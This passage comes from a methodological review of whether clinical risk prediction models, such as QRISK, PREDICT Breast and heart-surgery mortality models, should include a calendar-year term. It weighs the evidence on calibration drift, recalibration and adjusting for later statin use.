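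The year term f(d) adds the same amount to the log-odds of every patient seen on the same date. Because probability always rises with the log-odds, the patient with the higher risk before f(d) is added still has the higher risk afterwards. The same holds in a Cox model, where the risk is 1 − S₀(t)^exp(L + f(d)) and L is the rest of the linear predictor. S₀(t) lies between 0 and 1, so the risk rises whenever L + f(d) does. Among patients seen on one date, adding f(d) therefore changes the calibration but not the AUROC.

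The proof assumes that the other weights stay the same when f(d) is added. Refitting a model with the date can change those weights, as in the example of body mass index, and that can reorder patients slightly. Interactions with the date can reorder patients directly. Suppose patients A and B differ only in that A has atrial fibrillation and B is older, which adds 0.6 to B's log hazard. With the weights above, atrial fibrillation adds 0.875 to A's log hazard in 2005, so A has the higher risk. In 2015 it adds only 0.475, so B has the higher risk.

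Adding a year term can raise the AUROC in a test that pools several years, even without interactions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with risks of 4%, 10% and 25%, the AUROC was 0.72, and it was 0.71 when event rates were 40% lower. If these two groups are pooled as patients from an earlier and a later year, a model without the date gives both groups the same three risks and has an AUROC of 0.71. With a correct year term, the model gives the later group risks of 2.4%, 6% and 15%, and the AUROC rises to 0.73, higher than in either year alone. The entire gain comes from pairs of patients seen in different years. Doctors choosing whom to treat this month don't compare patients from different years, so a fair test of a year term reports the AUROC separately for each year.

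### Age and birth year already contain the date

Because birth year and age together give the calendar year, apart from rounding, a model that contains both has a year term even if its developers never added one:

β_age × age + β_birth × birth year = (β_age − β_birth) × age + β_birth × calendar year

For example, a model with a weight of 0.070 for each year of age and −0.041 for each calendar year makes the same predictions as one with 0.029 for age and −0.041 for birth year, once the constants are adjusted. The hazard ratio for a year of age is 1.07 in the first version and 1.03 in the second. Both are correct, because the first compares people of different ages seen in the same year and the second compares people born in the same year but seen at different ages. If developers enter age, calendar year and birth year together as linear terms, the software has to drop one.

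Giving a model the date indirectly, through age and birth year, can also make extrapolation harder to notice. Suppose a model trained on patients from 2000 to 2010 makes a prediction in 2025 for someone aged 60 and born in 1965. The training data include people aged 60, who were born between about 1940 and 1950, and people born in 1965, who were then about 35 to 45. No training patient had both values, but a routine check that each input lies within its training range would miss this.

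A model can't learn a trend over time if all its predictions are made from the same date. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* (Rahimian, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2018) predicted hospital admissions for 4.6 million patients in England, all from a baseline of 1 January 2010. Age and birth year are equivalent in such data, and there are no patients with a different baseline year for comparison.

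In the same study, the researchers also replaced yes-or-no entries for past diagnoses with the number of days since the first diagnosis, and made similar changes for admissions and tests. Together with 13 more predictors, this raised the AUROC of a boosted-tree model from 0.779 to 0.848. Such intervals don't give the date directly, because they would be the same for patients with identical histories in 2010 and 2020. They can still partly reveal it when a database begins on a fixed day, because the longest possible interval then grows every year.

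### Recording the cause instead of the year

A year term makes the same adjustment for everyone in a given year, but many changes reach hospitals at different times. Suppose two hospitals of equal size each record 20% more heart attacks after adopting a more sensitive troponin test, one in 2012 and the other in 2016. Between those dates, a model with a category for each year would estimate a rise of 10% for both. Its predictions would be about 8% too low at the first hospital and 10% too high at the second. A model with an indicator for which test the hospital used would be right at both.

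Recording the cause also removes the need to extrapolate, because once a hospital has the new test, the indicator has the same value in 2030 as in 2017, and developers have already estimated its effect. If the test affects a predictor, they can let the indicator change only that predictor's weight.

A model can use the cause of a change instead of the date only when someone knows the cause and the record contains it. Jenkins and colleagues similarly note that developers can add a time factor for a sudden change only if they expect it. Their example is less invasive coronary surgery, one of the changes that led EuroSCORE to overestimate deaths. Recording which operation each patient had would capture that change better than the year of surgery. The year is more useful for a slow trend with many small causes that nobody records completely, such as better diets, less smoking and quicker treatment.

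### Dates in machine-learning models for tables

Few of the public datasets used to compare machine-learning methods can be used to test a date input. *TabReD* (2024) counted 53 that might contain drift, but only 15 of them had dates. It therefore assembled a benchmark of dated tables from online competitions and a technology company, covering tasks such as insurance, cooking times and weather. None of the tables concerns patients, so the results are only indirect evidence about clinical models.

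On this benchmark, the first study by Cai and Ye entered the date into three neural networks in several ways and measured the average change in performance. Entering it as a single number made almost no difference (−0.05%), and splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second made performance slightly worse (−0.39%). Combining waves with a trend improved performance by 0.54%, mostly because the simplest network improved by 1.31%, while another improved by only 0.01%.

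Their second study, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), uses the date to adjust the other inputs. A salary that counted as high ten years ago may be ordinary now. A clinical equivalent would be the number of diagnoses in a record, which says less about a patient's health as coding becomes more thorough. For each input x, the method computes

new x = γ(d) × reshaped x + β(d)

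The date determines the scale γ, the shift β and the amount of reshaping applied to reduce skew. In a linear model without the reshaping, this would be equivalent to adding a year term and an interaction between the date and each predictor.

Cai and Ye ranked 20 combinations of model and date method on the eight datasets. TabM, a network that averages many smaller ones, had an average rank of 7.25 without the date, 5.13 with the date as an input and 3.50 with the adjustment. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, ranked 4.38 without the date, ahead of every network that received the date as an ordinary input. The differences in performance behind these ranks were often tiny. On the insurance data, for example, TabM's AUROC was 0.964 both without the date and with the adjustment.

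*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) used smaller datasets, ten real and eight synthetic, and always tested on later periods. It compared training on all earlier periods with the date, on all earlier periods without the date, and on only the latest of those periods. The table gives the AUROC on later data for two boosted-tree methods.

| Method and data | All periods, with date | All periods, no date | Latest period only |
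|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, real data | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.752 |
| LightGBM, real data | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.706 |
| CatBoost, synthetic data | 0.730 | 0.613 | 0.684 |
| LightGBM, synthetic data | 0.687 | 0.617 | 0.662 |

On real data, adding the date made almost no difference, while discarding older records was clearly harmful. The date helped a great deal on the synthetic data, where the relations between predictors and outcome changed strongly. This fits the way trees work, since a tree can use the date to separate old relations from recent ones and apply the recent ones to later patients, while still learning from old records whatever has stayed the same.

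TabPFN is a network that takes a whole training table as input and predicts outcomes for new rows without further training. Helli and colleagues trained a version on millions of artificial tables in which some relations shifted over time, so that it would learn to project such shifts forward. On synthetic test data it reached an AUROC of 0.844, against 0.749 for the best competitor. On real data its AUROC was 0.822 against 0.820, but its calibration was better, with an average gap between predicted and observed rates of 0.062 against 0.083. Helli and colleagues note that real shifts are more complex and harder to project.

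### Dates in models of whole health histories

Newer models process a patient's history as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words, and each event can include several kinds of time. *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* describes BEHRT, an early example, which represents each entry by its diagnosis or drug, the patient's age, and the position of the visit in the sequence, but not the calendar date.

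Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, also leaves the date out. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The inputs were each person's diagnoses and their age at each one, along with sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol. Participants joined between 2006 and 2010 at ages 37 to 73, so they were born between about 1933 and 1973. A diagnosis at age 30 therefore dates from about 1963 to 2003, and one at age 75 from 2008 or later. Because the model has neither the date nor the birth year, its age effect mixes ageing with decades of change in medicine.

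Shmatko and colleagues also tested Delphi-2M on diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022, a year or more after its training data ended. The average AUROC was 0.69, and they found no substantial shift in diagnostic patterns. This supports the model's ranking of patients, but a missing year term can't be detected from the AUROC in a single year, for the reason given in the proof above.

Other sequence models also receive the date, directly or indirectly. The neural networks in *LifeSentence* (2026) receive age divided by 100 and the birth year minus 1900, also divided by 100. These two inputs add up to the number of years since 1900, divided by 100, so they supply the date even though it is not a separate input. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) gives each event its calendar year as well as the person's age. If the model learns a separate representation for each year, as sequence models often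 do, it has the same difficulty with a new year as a regression with yearly categories.

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) describes life2vec, a model that includes all three parts of the age-period-cohort identity. Each event has the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008, and each sequence begins with the birth year. The researchers trained the model on Danish work and health records from 2008 to 2015 and predicted who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. Because everyone had the same prediction date, the day numbers served mainly to show how long before that date each event happened. The test set was a random sample of people with this same prediction date, so the good results do not show how well the model would predict from a later one. In training, the day numbers stopped at about 2,900. For a prediction in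 January 2026, the latest events would have numbers near 6,600, and the model would have to extrapolate.

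## Does adding the year improve predictions for later patients?

If a trend continues, a year term should bring later patients' predicted risks closer to their actual event rates. Few researchers have tested this on patients seen after the training data ended, and the two most direct tests disagree. In English general practice, a year term removed most of the error in predicted cardiovascular risk. At a Manchester hospital, a model that included the year did worse at predicting death after heart surgery than three models that left it out.

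### The same ranking, but different treatment

Pate and colleagues (2019) measured how far a patient's predicted risk depends on developers' choices. They applied QRISK3's entry rules to English general practice records, linked to hospital and death records, which gave them 3.86 million patients. They built five Cox models, each adding predictors to the one before. The final model would move 3,792,474 people in England below the treatment threshold. They ran that model twice, once replacing missing measurements with averages, as the QRISK calculator does, and once estimating them from the rest of the patient's record.

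The table shows how each step changed the predictions for 200,000 women whom the researchers picked at random and kept out of training. The AUROC here is Harrell's C, a version for data on the time until an event.

| Model | What it adds | Middle 95% of risks for women at 9–10% under model A | Women at 10% or more under model A who fall below 10% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | QRISK2's predictors | – | – | 0.86 |
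| B | QRISK3's extra predictors | 8.0–13.5% | 4% | 0.87 |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickened heart muscle, numbers of recent records and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 5% | 0.87 |
| D | Date of entry | 4.9–15.0% | 11% | 0.87 |
| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 12% | 0.87 |
| F | Better estimates of missing values | 4.4–16.3% | 13% | 0.87 |

The date changed individual risks more than any other addition. It lowered the bottom of the range from 7.7% to 4.9%, so the predicted risk for some women just below the statin threshold was about half what it was with QRISK2's predictors alone. The AUROC did not change at two decimal places, and for men it stayed at 0.84 from model A to model E. A hazard ratio of 0.96 per year compounds to a factor of about 0.48 between the first and last entrants. This is small compared with the difference in risk between people aged 25 and 84, so age dominates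 the ranking with or without the date.

Adding the date had a much larger effect on treatment for people registered with a practice on 1 January 2016. Of those with a risk of 10% or more under model A, 62% of women and 51% of men fell below that threshold under the model with the date, compared with 11% and 10% in the random sample. The effects differed because people entered the sample between 1998 and 2015, so the year term raised the risks of early entrants and lowered those of late ones. Everyone assessed in 2016 was at the end of the trend, so the term lowered all their risks.

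A rough calculation shows how the fall could be so large. Suppose a person is assessed in 2016, 14 years after the typical patient in the training data. The year term multiplies that person's event rate by 0.96¹⁴, or 0.56, so a ten-year risk of 17% becomes 10%. Everyone the old model placed between 10% and 17% would then lose eligibility for routine treatment, and many people above the 10% threshold are in that band. Pate and colleagues estimated that, of the 6.7 million people in England at or above 10%, the full model would move 3.8 million below it.

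These results don't show which model is right for a patient seen in 2016. The random test sample covered the same entry years as the training data, so the test did not require the model to extend the trend. Predictions for the 2016 patients did, but the records ended the day before those predictions began, so the researchers had no outcomes to compare them with. The AUROC of 0.87 for both models doesn't show which is right either, because AUROC does not measure calibration.

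### Training before 2010 and testing afterwards

Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, ran the missing test by dividing the same 3.86 million patients by date. They trained the models on the 3.05 million who entered before 1 January 2010, ignoring anything that happened to those patients after that day, and tested the models on the 803,000 who entered later. The records ended on 31 December 2015, so the later patients had at most six years of follow-up, and the models predicted five-year risk instead.

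The first model used QRISK3's predictors and no date. It fitted the training patients well but gave the later ones risks that were clearly too high. (One sentence in the paper's results calls the error "under prediction", but the abstract and discussion call it overprediction, and only overprediction is consistent with the later results.) The second model added the date of entry and was much better calibrated on the later patients, though the second highest of the ten risk groups remained miscalibrated for both sexes.

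| Later patients | Average five-year risk without the date | Average five-year risk with the date | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.28% | 0.83% | 35.7% |
| Men | 1.91% | 1.27% | 33.3% |

If the second model is right on average, the first predicted about 55% too many events among women and 50% too many among men. The size of the correction also agrees with the 2019 estimate. A decline of 4% a year takes about 11 years to lower risk by 36%. The later patients entered between 2010 and 2015, while many of the earlier ones entered on the first day of the study in January 1998, because the rules gave that date to everyone who was already 25 and registered for at least a year. A further analysis, which adjusted for statins that patients started after entry, gave reductions of 33.2% and 32.7%. (The abstract gives the first of these, which belongs to women, as the main result for men.)

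This is the best evidence for a year term in a clinical model, because the test patients came after the training patients and the year term removed a large error. However, after 1998 people could enter the study only by turning 25 or joining a new practice, so the later patients were younger, with an average age of 37, compared with 43 for men and 45 for women in the training data. Most had a very low risk, and few were close enough to the treatment threshold for the difference between the models to change their treatment.

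The same rule means that the date of entry separates long-standing patients from new arrivals as well as early years from late ones. If people who change practice are healthier than their recorded predictors suggest, the year term could partly reflect this. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Pate and colleagues counted events by the calendar year in which they happened, regardless of when the patient entered, the rate still fell by about 4% a year in women and 3% in men.

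The study also compared the year term only with making no adjustment. A developer in 2010 who had noticed the fall in cardiovascular disease could have recalibrated the old model to the most recent patients, and the study does not show whether the year term would have predicted better than this. Pate and colleagues called the drop in predicted risk drastic and asked other researchers to reproduce it in a different database before anyone changed practice.

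### A heart surgery unit where the year term did worst

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues compared a year term with updating in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*. Their data covered 10,770 major heart operations at Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester between January 2009 and June 2019, and the outcome was death in hospital. The data lacked two of the predictors in EuroSCORE II, a later version of the surgical score that overestimated deaths in Britain and Ireland, so all the models used the rest. The researchers trained the models on the 3,021 operations from 2009–2011, including 92 in which the patient died in hospital, and tested them on the next 7,749.

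They compared four logistic regressions:

- The first stayed as it was after 2011.
- The second started out the same, but the researchers recalibrated it at the start of each year.
- The third contained a straight-line year term, fitted once on the 2009–2011 data and then extended to 2019.
- The fourth was a Bayesian model that adjusted its weights after every operation. It predicted each patient's risk before learning the outcome, so no patient's own result could influence the prediction.

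Over the whole test period, the model with the year term was the worst on every measure. Its AUROC was 0.686 (95% interval 0.642 to 0.730), compared with 0.778 (0.747 to 0.809) for the Bayesian model. Its calibration intercept was −0.688, which means that the odds of death were on average about half of what it predicted. The yearly recalibrated model was about as well calibrated as the Bayesian model over the whole period, but it was measurably miscalibrated in 2015, and the unchanged model was measurably miscalibrated in 2014.

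The Bayesian model used a "forgetting factor" of 0.9997, which means that with each new operation, the weight of every earlier one is multiplied by 0.9997. Recent patients therefore count most, and none are dropped abruptly. At about 1,000 operations a year, an operation from a year ago has 74% of the weight of a new one, and one from five years ago has 21%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9997), or about 3,300 operations. Jenkins and colleagues chose the factor so that the model would have roughly as much information at any moment as the other models had from their 3,021 training patients. They note that another value might have worked better.

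Reducing the influence of older patients in this way lets all the weights change, whereas the year term changed only the intercept. That probably explains why the Bayesian model's ranking improved, from an AUROC of 0.72 in 2012 to 0.84 in 2018, when the other models scored between 0.67 and 0.75. The year term may also have made the ranking worse, because the test pooled seven and a half years of operations, and a trend that is too steep can rank a healthy patient from 2019 above a sick one from 2012.

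The comparison was not quite fair, because the Bayesian model and the recalibrated model used the outcomes of patients in the test period and the model with the year term did not. A developer could refit a model with a year term every January, but the experiment did not test this. It showed that extending a three-year trend over the next seven and a half years gave worse predictions than assuming no trend.

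### Why the two results differ

The main reason is that three years with 92 deaths contain almost no information about a trend. For a logistic regression with a fairly rare outcome, the standard error of the year term is approximately

1 / (spread of the dates × √number of events)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the dates in years. For operations spread evenly over three years it is 0.87, so the standard error is 1 / (0.87 × √92), or about 0.12. The 95% margin is then ±0.24 a year on the log-odds scale. The middle of the test period lies a little over five years after the middle of the training period, and by then the margin has grown to ±1.25, enough to make the predicted odds of death three and a half times too high or too low. By June 2019 the odds could be wrong by a factor of more than eight.

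The actual error, a factor of two, is well inside that range. A slope of 0.13 a year, only about one standard error from zero, would be enough to cause it if the hospital's underlying risk had stayed level. The fitted trend must have been upward, because the model predicted too many deaths and did worse than the model without a date. The trend was too steep, though it may have had the right sign, since mortality rose from 3.0% in the training period to 4.1% in the test period.

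The English data include far more events. Among women alone, 86,547 had a cardiovascular event between 1998 and 2015. With entry dates that vary by about four years, the formula gives a margin of ±0.002 a year. The 2020 study had fewer events because it used only those before 2010, but even with a quarter as many, the error from chance would be less than 4% after 11 years.

| | English general practice, 2020 study | Manchester heart surgery |
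|---|---|---|
| Patients in training | 3.05 million | 3,021 |
| Length of training period | 12 years | 3 years |
| Length of test period | 6 years | 7.5 years |
| Test period as a multiple of training period | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Year term compared with | The same model without it | The same model without it, yearly recalibration, Bayesian updating |
| Effect of the year term | Removed most of the overprediction | Predicted odds about twice too high |

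A large sample reduces the risk that a trend is due to chance, but a year term improves predictions for later patients only if the trend continues. The decline in English cardiovascular disease had lasted for the whole training period and appeared in the records of hundreds of practices, so it could reasonably be expected to continue for a few more years. A trend in deaths at one surgical unit is less likely to continue, because deaths there depend on a small number of surgeons and on which patients they accept, and either can change in a single year. The fall in national mortality after heart surgery over the previous decade would have been a poor guide to mortality at Wythenshawe.

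These differences suggest an easy check. A developer can calculate the uncertainty of the year term at the date when doctors will use the model, not only at the end of the data, and compare it with the error that the term is meant to correct. In the English case, the term corrected an error of about 50% with an uncertainty of a few per cent. In Manchester, the uncertainty was several times larger than any drift the researchers could reasonably have expected.

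### Newer English records and a smaller error

More recent work on English patients again finds overprediction that grows with the date. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled cardiovascular risk under different treatments, such as starting a statin or losing weight. They used data on 4 million people who entered the records from 2005 onwards, with follow-up until March 2020. They trained the models on a random half of these people and tested them on the other half.

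A supplement to the paper compares the model's five-year predictions with outcomes when the model was applied one, two, three, four and five years after each person's entry. At one year, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.1 percentage points. At five years it was 0.4 points for both sexes, and the model overpredicted events. The AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.838 for women and from 0.845 to 0.814 for men, probably because many high-risk people had already had an event and left the group. Sperrin and colleagues link the overprediction, which they describe as not large, to the trend that Pate's group had found.

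Whether a 0.4-point gap is large depends on the size of the underlying risk. In the 2020 study, the year term lowered average five-year risk by 0.46 points for women and 0.64 for men, which the researchers considered drastic because it was a third of the total. The 0.4-point gap is not strictly comparable with those changes, since people in the newer test were five years past entry and probably had higher risks. But a gap that looks tiny on a 0 to 100% chart can still be a substantial share of a young adult's risk. The gap also varied between people, and at five years a tenth of the women had predictions at least 1.1 points away from the observed rate.

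The design also makes the error smaller than a real delay would. The researchers made new predictions for each person up to five years after they entered, and did not set aside the latest calendar years for testing. A new prediction in 2010 for someone who entered in 2005 therefore still fell within the period the model had learned from. If event rates fell by 4% a year, a five-year gap would make predictions about 23% too high, compared with roughly 50% in the 2020 test.

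The overprediction may also have arisen because people who go five years without a cardiovascular event are likely to be healthier than others with the same blood pressure and cholesterol, in ways the record doesn't show. A model trained on people at entry would overestimate their risk even if the disease had not become rarer. The model in this test had no year term, so the result is evidence about whether one might be needed, but not about whether adding it would work.

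### A year term in clinical use

At least one widely used tool already includes the year. PREDICT Breast estimates survival for women with early breast cancer and their expected benefit from treatments such as chemotherapy. Until recently it was based on data from women diagnosed in eastern England between 1999 and 2003. Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, rebuilt it as version 3.0 using data from 35,474 women diagnosed there between 2000 and 2017. They included year of diagnosis as a linear term in a Cox model. The hazard ratio per year was about 0.95 for death from breast cancer, whether or not the tumour had oestrogen receptors, and 0.98 for death from other causes.

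The researchers tested both versions on women in the rest of England. In the West Midlands, 2,319 women died of breast cancer within ten years. The old version predicted 3,062 deaths, 32% too many, and the new one predicted 2,407, 4% too many. The new version ranked women by risk about as well as the old one, with an AUROC of 0.795 against 0.782. Of the 10,053 women the old version placed at medium or high risk, which would make them candidates for chemotherapy, the new one placed 38% at low risk.

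Other researchers have since compared the old version with 3.0 or its successor, 3.1, in three more countries:

| Patients | Measure | Error of version 2.2 | Error of version 3.0 or 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, diagnosed 2000–2017 | Breast cancer deaths within ten years | 32% too many | 4% too many |
| Sweden, aged 40 or under, 2008–2019 | Average gap in five-year mortality | 5.1 points | 0.7 points |
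| China, 2010–2020 | Predicted survival | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Netherlands, 2005–2013 | Ten-year survival | 1.6 points too low | 1.9 points too high |

The Swedish figures come from *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* and the Chinese ones from *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool*. The Chinese study found the newer version slightly worse at ranking patients, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.771. Vreven, Verheul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, found version 3.1 slightly better at ranking 101,282 Dutch women, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.768. Its predictions were also closer to observed survival in most of the 36 subgroups, though not among women over 75.

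These results can't isolate the effect of the year term, because version 3.0 also had nearly seven times as many training patients as the first version, new curves for age and tumour size, and the benefits and harms of radiotherapy. Refitting the model on women diagnosed up to 2017 would have removed some of the old version's overprediction even without the year. The English test used the same calendar years as the training data, and the Swedish and Chinese patients were diagnosed at most two or three years later, so nobody has yet tested the linear trend far beyond those years. With the published weight, the predicted rate of death from breast cancer for a woman with an oestrogen-sensitive tumour is 35% lower if she is diagnosed in 2026 than if she had been diagnosed in 2017 with the same characteristics. If doctors enter the current year and the tool extends the trend, that difference grows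 every year whether or not treatment is still improving.

The year can't make up for a missing predictor. Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, studied 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over. The tool predicted that 60.3% would be alive after ten years, but 48.2% were. The gap was 2.1 points for women with no other recorded illness, which chance could explain, and 23.6 points for those with three other illnesses. PREDICT does not include other illnesses as a predictor, so it gives a frail woman the same chance of dying from another cause as a healthy woman of the same age. A developer who saw only the average error might have tried to correct it with a steeper or flatter year term, which would have made the predictions for healthy older women worse.

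### How the cardiovascular scores in use deal with trends

None of the main scores for cardiovascular risk contains a year term. Their developers keep them current by replacing or adjusting the whole model.

QRISK's developers use a moving window of records, adding the newest years and occasionally dropping the oldest. This reduces the error caused by falling event rates but doesn't remove it. Suppose patients enter evenly over 18 years while event rates fall by 4% a year. Someone assessed at the end of the window comes nine years after the average entrant, and the model overestimates that person's event rate by about 44%. When the window and the patients being assessed both move forward a year, the lag and the error stay the same. An older comparison is consistent with this pattern. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* reports that QRISK2's ten-year risks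 were on average 3.2 percentage points below those estimated from English records for people assessed in 1998–2001, and 2.2 points above them for people assessed in 2006–2010.

The usual tests of these scores could not have revealed the problem. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues developed QRISK3 in 981 general practices and tested it in 328 others, which shows that it works in new practices but doesn't show whether it works in years outside the development data. Its successor, QR4, was trained on 9.98 million people and tested on 6.79 million. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reports that QR4 ranked women by risk slightly better than QRISK3 did, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.831, and that the improvement for men was similar. QR4 adds predictors such as chronic lung disease, some cancers and complications of pregnancy, but not the date.

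Pate and colleagues consider the moving window inconsistent. Developers drop the records of the 1990s because event rates were higher then, but they treat rates as constant across the years they keep. The criticism is fair, but the moving window has one advantage over a year term, since it never produces an event rate lower than any the developers have observed. If cardiovascular disease stopped declining, the window would eventually catch up with the new rate, while a year term would keep lowering predicted risks until someone refitted it.

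*Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* explains that the American Heart Association developed the PREVENT equations partly because people smoked less, had lower cholesterol and took more blood pressure drugs, and because the older equations risked overestimating cardiovascular disease. The developers trained the new equations on 25 datasets with more than 3 million people and tested them on 21 others. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function and treatment among the inputs. The equations therefore account for any change in risk that these inputs capture, but they would need another update to account for the rest, such as the effects of changes in diet or air quality.

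Europe's SCORE2 replaced a score whose cohorts began before 1986. SCORE2's own 45 cohorts, with 677,684 people, began between 1990 and 2009, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*, so they were not recent when the score appeared. The developers therefore adjusted the score to current conditions after training it. They sorted countries into four regions by cardiovascular death rate, and *Beyond SCORE2* notes that the same patient's predicted risk is 3.5 to 4 times higher in the highest region than in the lowest. Region stands in for causes of disease that the score does not measure and that vary between places, much as a year term would for causes that change over time. Unlike a year term, the regional adjustment uses observed death rates, which developers can update when new statistics arrive. The review *Risk estimation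 for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* considers this ability to recalibrate repeatedly crucial when choosing a score.

*Development of an Australian cardiovascular disease mortality risk score* reports that deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen considerably each year since the studies used to develop the score began. For each five-year age group of men and women, the developers replaced the score's baseline with an estimated national death rate for 2016. The national statistics ended in 2013, so they had to project three years ahead, but they started from a recent national rate instead of using a trend fitted inside the model. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* reports that cancer survival models that ignore improving survival overestimate the risk of recently diagnosed patients. It corrects this by re-estimating the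 baseline from recent follow-up, without including the year as a predictor.

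## Does a time trend show a change in illness, in treatment or in recording?

A year term, a moving window of records and a projected death rate all lower predicted risks when recorded events become rarer, whatever the cause. The cause matters to a doctor deciding whether to offer a statin. Suppose that, among 100 people with the same predictors, the number with a recorded cardiovascular event within ten years falls from 12 to 9 over a decade. The table gives three possible causes of this fall.

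| Reason for the fall | People who have an event | People with an event on record | Later patients' risk without a statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air makes the disease rarer | 12, then 9 | 12, then 9 | 9% |
| Hospitals record events less completely | 12, then 12 | 12, then 9 | 12% |
| Everyone starts a statin soon after the assessment, which prevents a quarter of events | 12, then 9 | 12, then 9 | 12% |

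A model that follows the trend predicts 9% in every row. This is below England's 10% threshold, so doctors would stop routinely offering these people a statin. That is right if cleaner air caused the fall. If hospitals now miss a quarter of events, the fall comes from recording and the real risk is still 12%. If statins caused the fall, patients would lose the treatment that lowered their risk, and the risk would return to 12%. Changes in recording can also push a trend upwards while illness stays almost level, as happened with coded sepsis in American hospitals.

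A treatment causes this problem only when the doctor is deciding whether to give it. If better control of blood pressure caused the fall, and patients will keep receiving it, 9% is the right figure for a decision about statins. Even if statins caused the fall, 9% is the right figure for a hospital planning how many beds it will need, as long as people keep taking them.

### Treatment that starts after the prediction

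QRISK3's developers excluded people already taking statins, but many others started them during the ten years of follow-up. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia call this "treatment drop-in" in their *Invited Commentary*, and point out that doctors who offer treatment to people at high risk implicitly assume that the score gives the risk without treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues note in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025) that QRISK3 ignores these later statins. Its predictions are therefore risks "under current care", meaning the care that patients in the data received. A person may have a low score because similar people started a statin a few years later.

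Researchers modelled the risk of death from pneumonia to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending these patients home because of their low scores could have harmed them by removing the care that had lowered their risk.

Adding the treatment as a predictor doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand cardiovascular model (unrelated to the breast cancer tool of the same name). For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the drug entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. The drugs are unlikely to be harming her. As with statins, the entry partly stands for the reason doctors prescribe the drugs, here a history of high blood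 pressure, which the model does not include.

Training only on people who don't take the drugs would give her about 11% again, because those people are healthier than she is. Developers could also exclude everyone who starts treatment later, but this selects people using information from after the prediction and tends to remove those whose health was getting worse.

### How reweighting recovers the untreated risk

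A marginal structural model estimates what would have happened if nobody had started the treatment. It does this by giving extra weight to untreated people who resemble those who were treated.

In an invented example, 1,000 people look identical when a doctor predicts their risk. By a check-up a year later, 200 of them have developed high blood pressure. Without statins, the risk of an event would be 20% for these 200 people and 5% for the other 800, giving 40 events in each group and an overall risk of 8%. But doctors give statins to half of the first group and a tenth of the second, and the drugs prevent a quarter of events in those who take them.

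| Group at the check-up | Start a statin | Events among them | Do not start | Events among them | Weight for each person who does not start | Weighted people | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 100 | 15 | 100 | 20 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 200 | 40 |
| Normal blood pressure | 80 | 3 | 720 | 36 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 18 | 820 | 56 | | 1,000 | 80 |

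A model that ignores statin use estimates a risk of 74/1,000, or 7.4%. A model that excludes everyone who started a statin estimates 56/820, or 6.8%, which is further from the correct 8%. Weighting each untreated person by 1 divided by the probability that someone with their blood pressure would go without a statin gives the correct figure, 80/1,000, because the 100 untreated people with high blood pressure then represent all 200.

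The check-up results affect only the weights, and the final model still predicts from what the doctor knows on the first day. An ordinary regression that included later measurements, such as blood pressure, could show whether a trend remained after allowing for them, but a doctor could not use it for a new patient, whose later measurements are not yet known.

Pate and colleagues applied this method to the English records in 2020, because they wanted to know whether statins explained the fall in cardiovascular disease. They updated each person's QRISK3 predictors and statin use every six months, giving ten time points over five years. For each person they then calculated

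weight = probability of the person's actual statin history, given the first day's predictors / probability of the same history, given those predictors and all later measurements

The numerator keeps the weights from becoming very large. In the invented example it is 0.82 for people who never start, so the weights become 1.64 and 0.91 and the estimated risk is still 8%. Pate and colleagues used the weights to fit a Cox model:

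event rate at time t = h₀(t) × exp(β_A × A(t) + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + γ × date of entry)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline event rate, and A(t) is 1 once a person has started a statin and 0 before. Setting A(t) to 0 throughout gives the untreated risk. If the date affected cardiovascular disease only through the growing use of statins, γ would be zero in this model, and adding the date would not change the average prediction.

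### The English trend after allowing for statins

Adding the date still lowered the predictions by about a third. Among women who entered the records from 2010 onwards, the average untreated five-year risk was 1.29% without the date and 0.86% with it, a reduction of 33.2%. Among men it was 1.94% without the date and 1.31% with it, a reduction of 32.7%. These reductions are close to those from the ordinary Cox models, so allowing for later statins made little difference.

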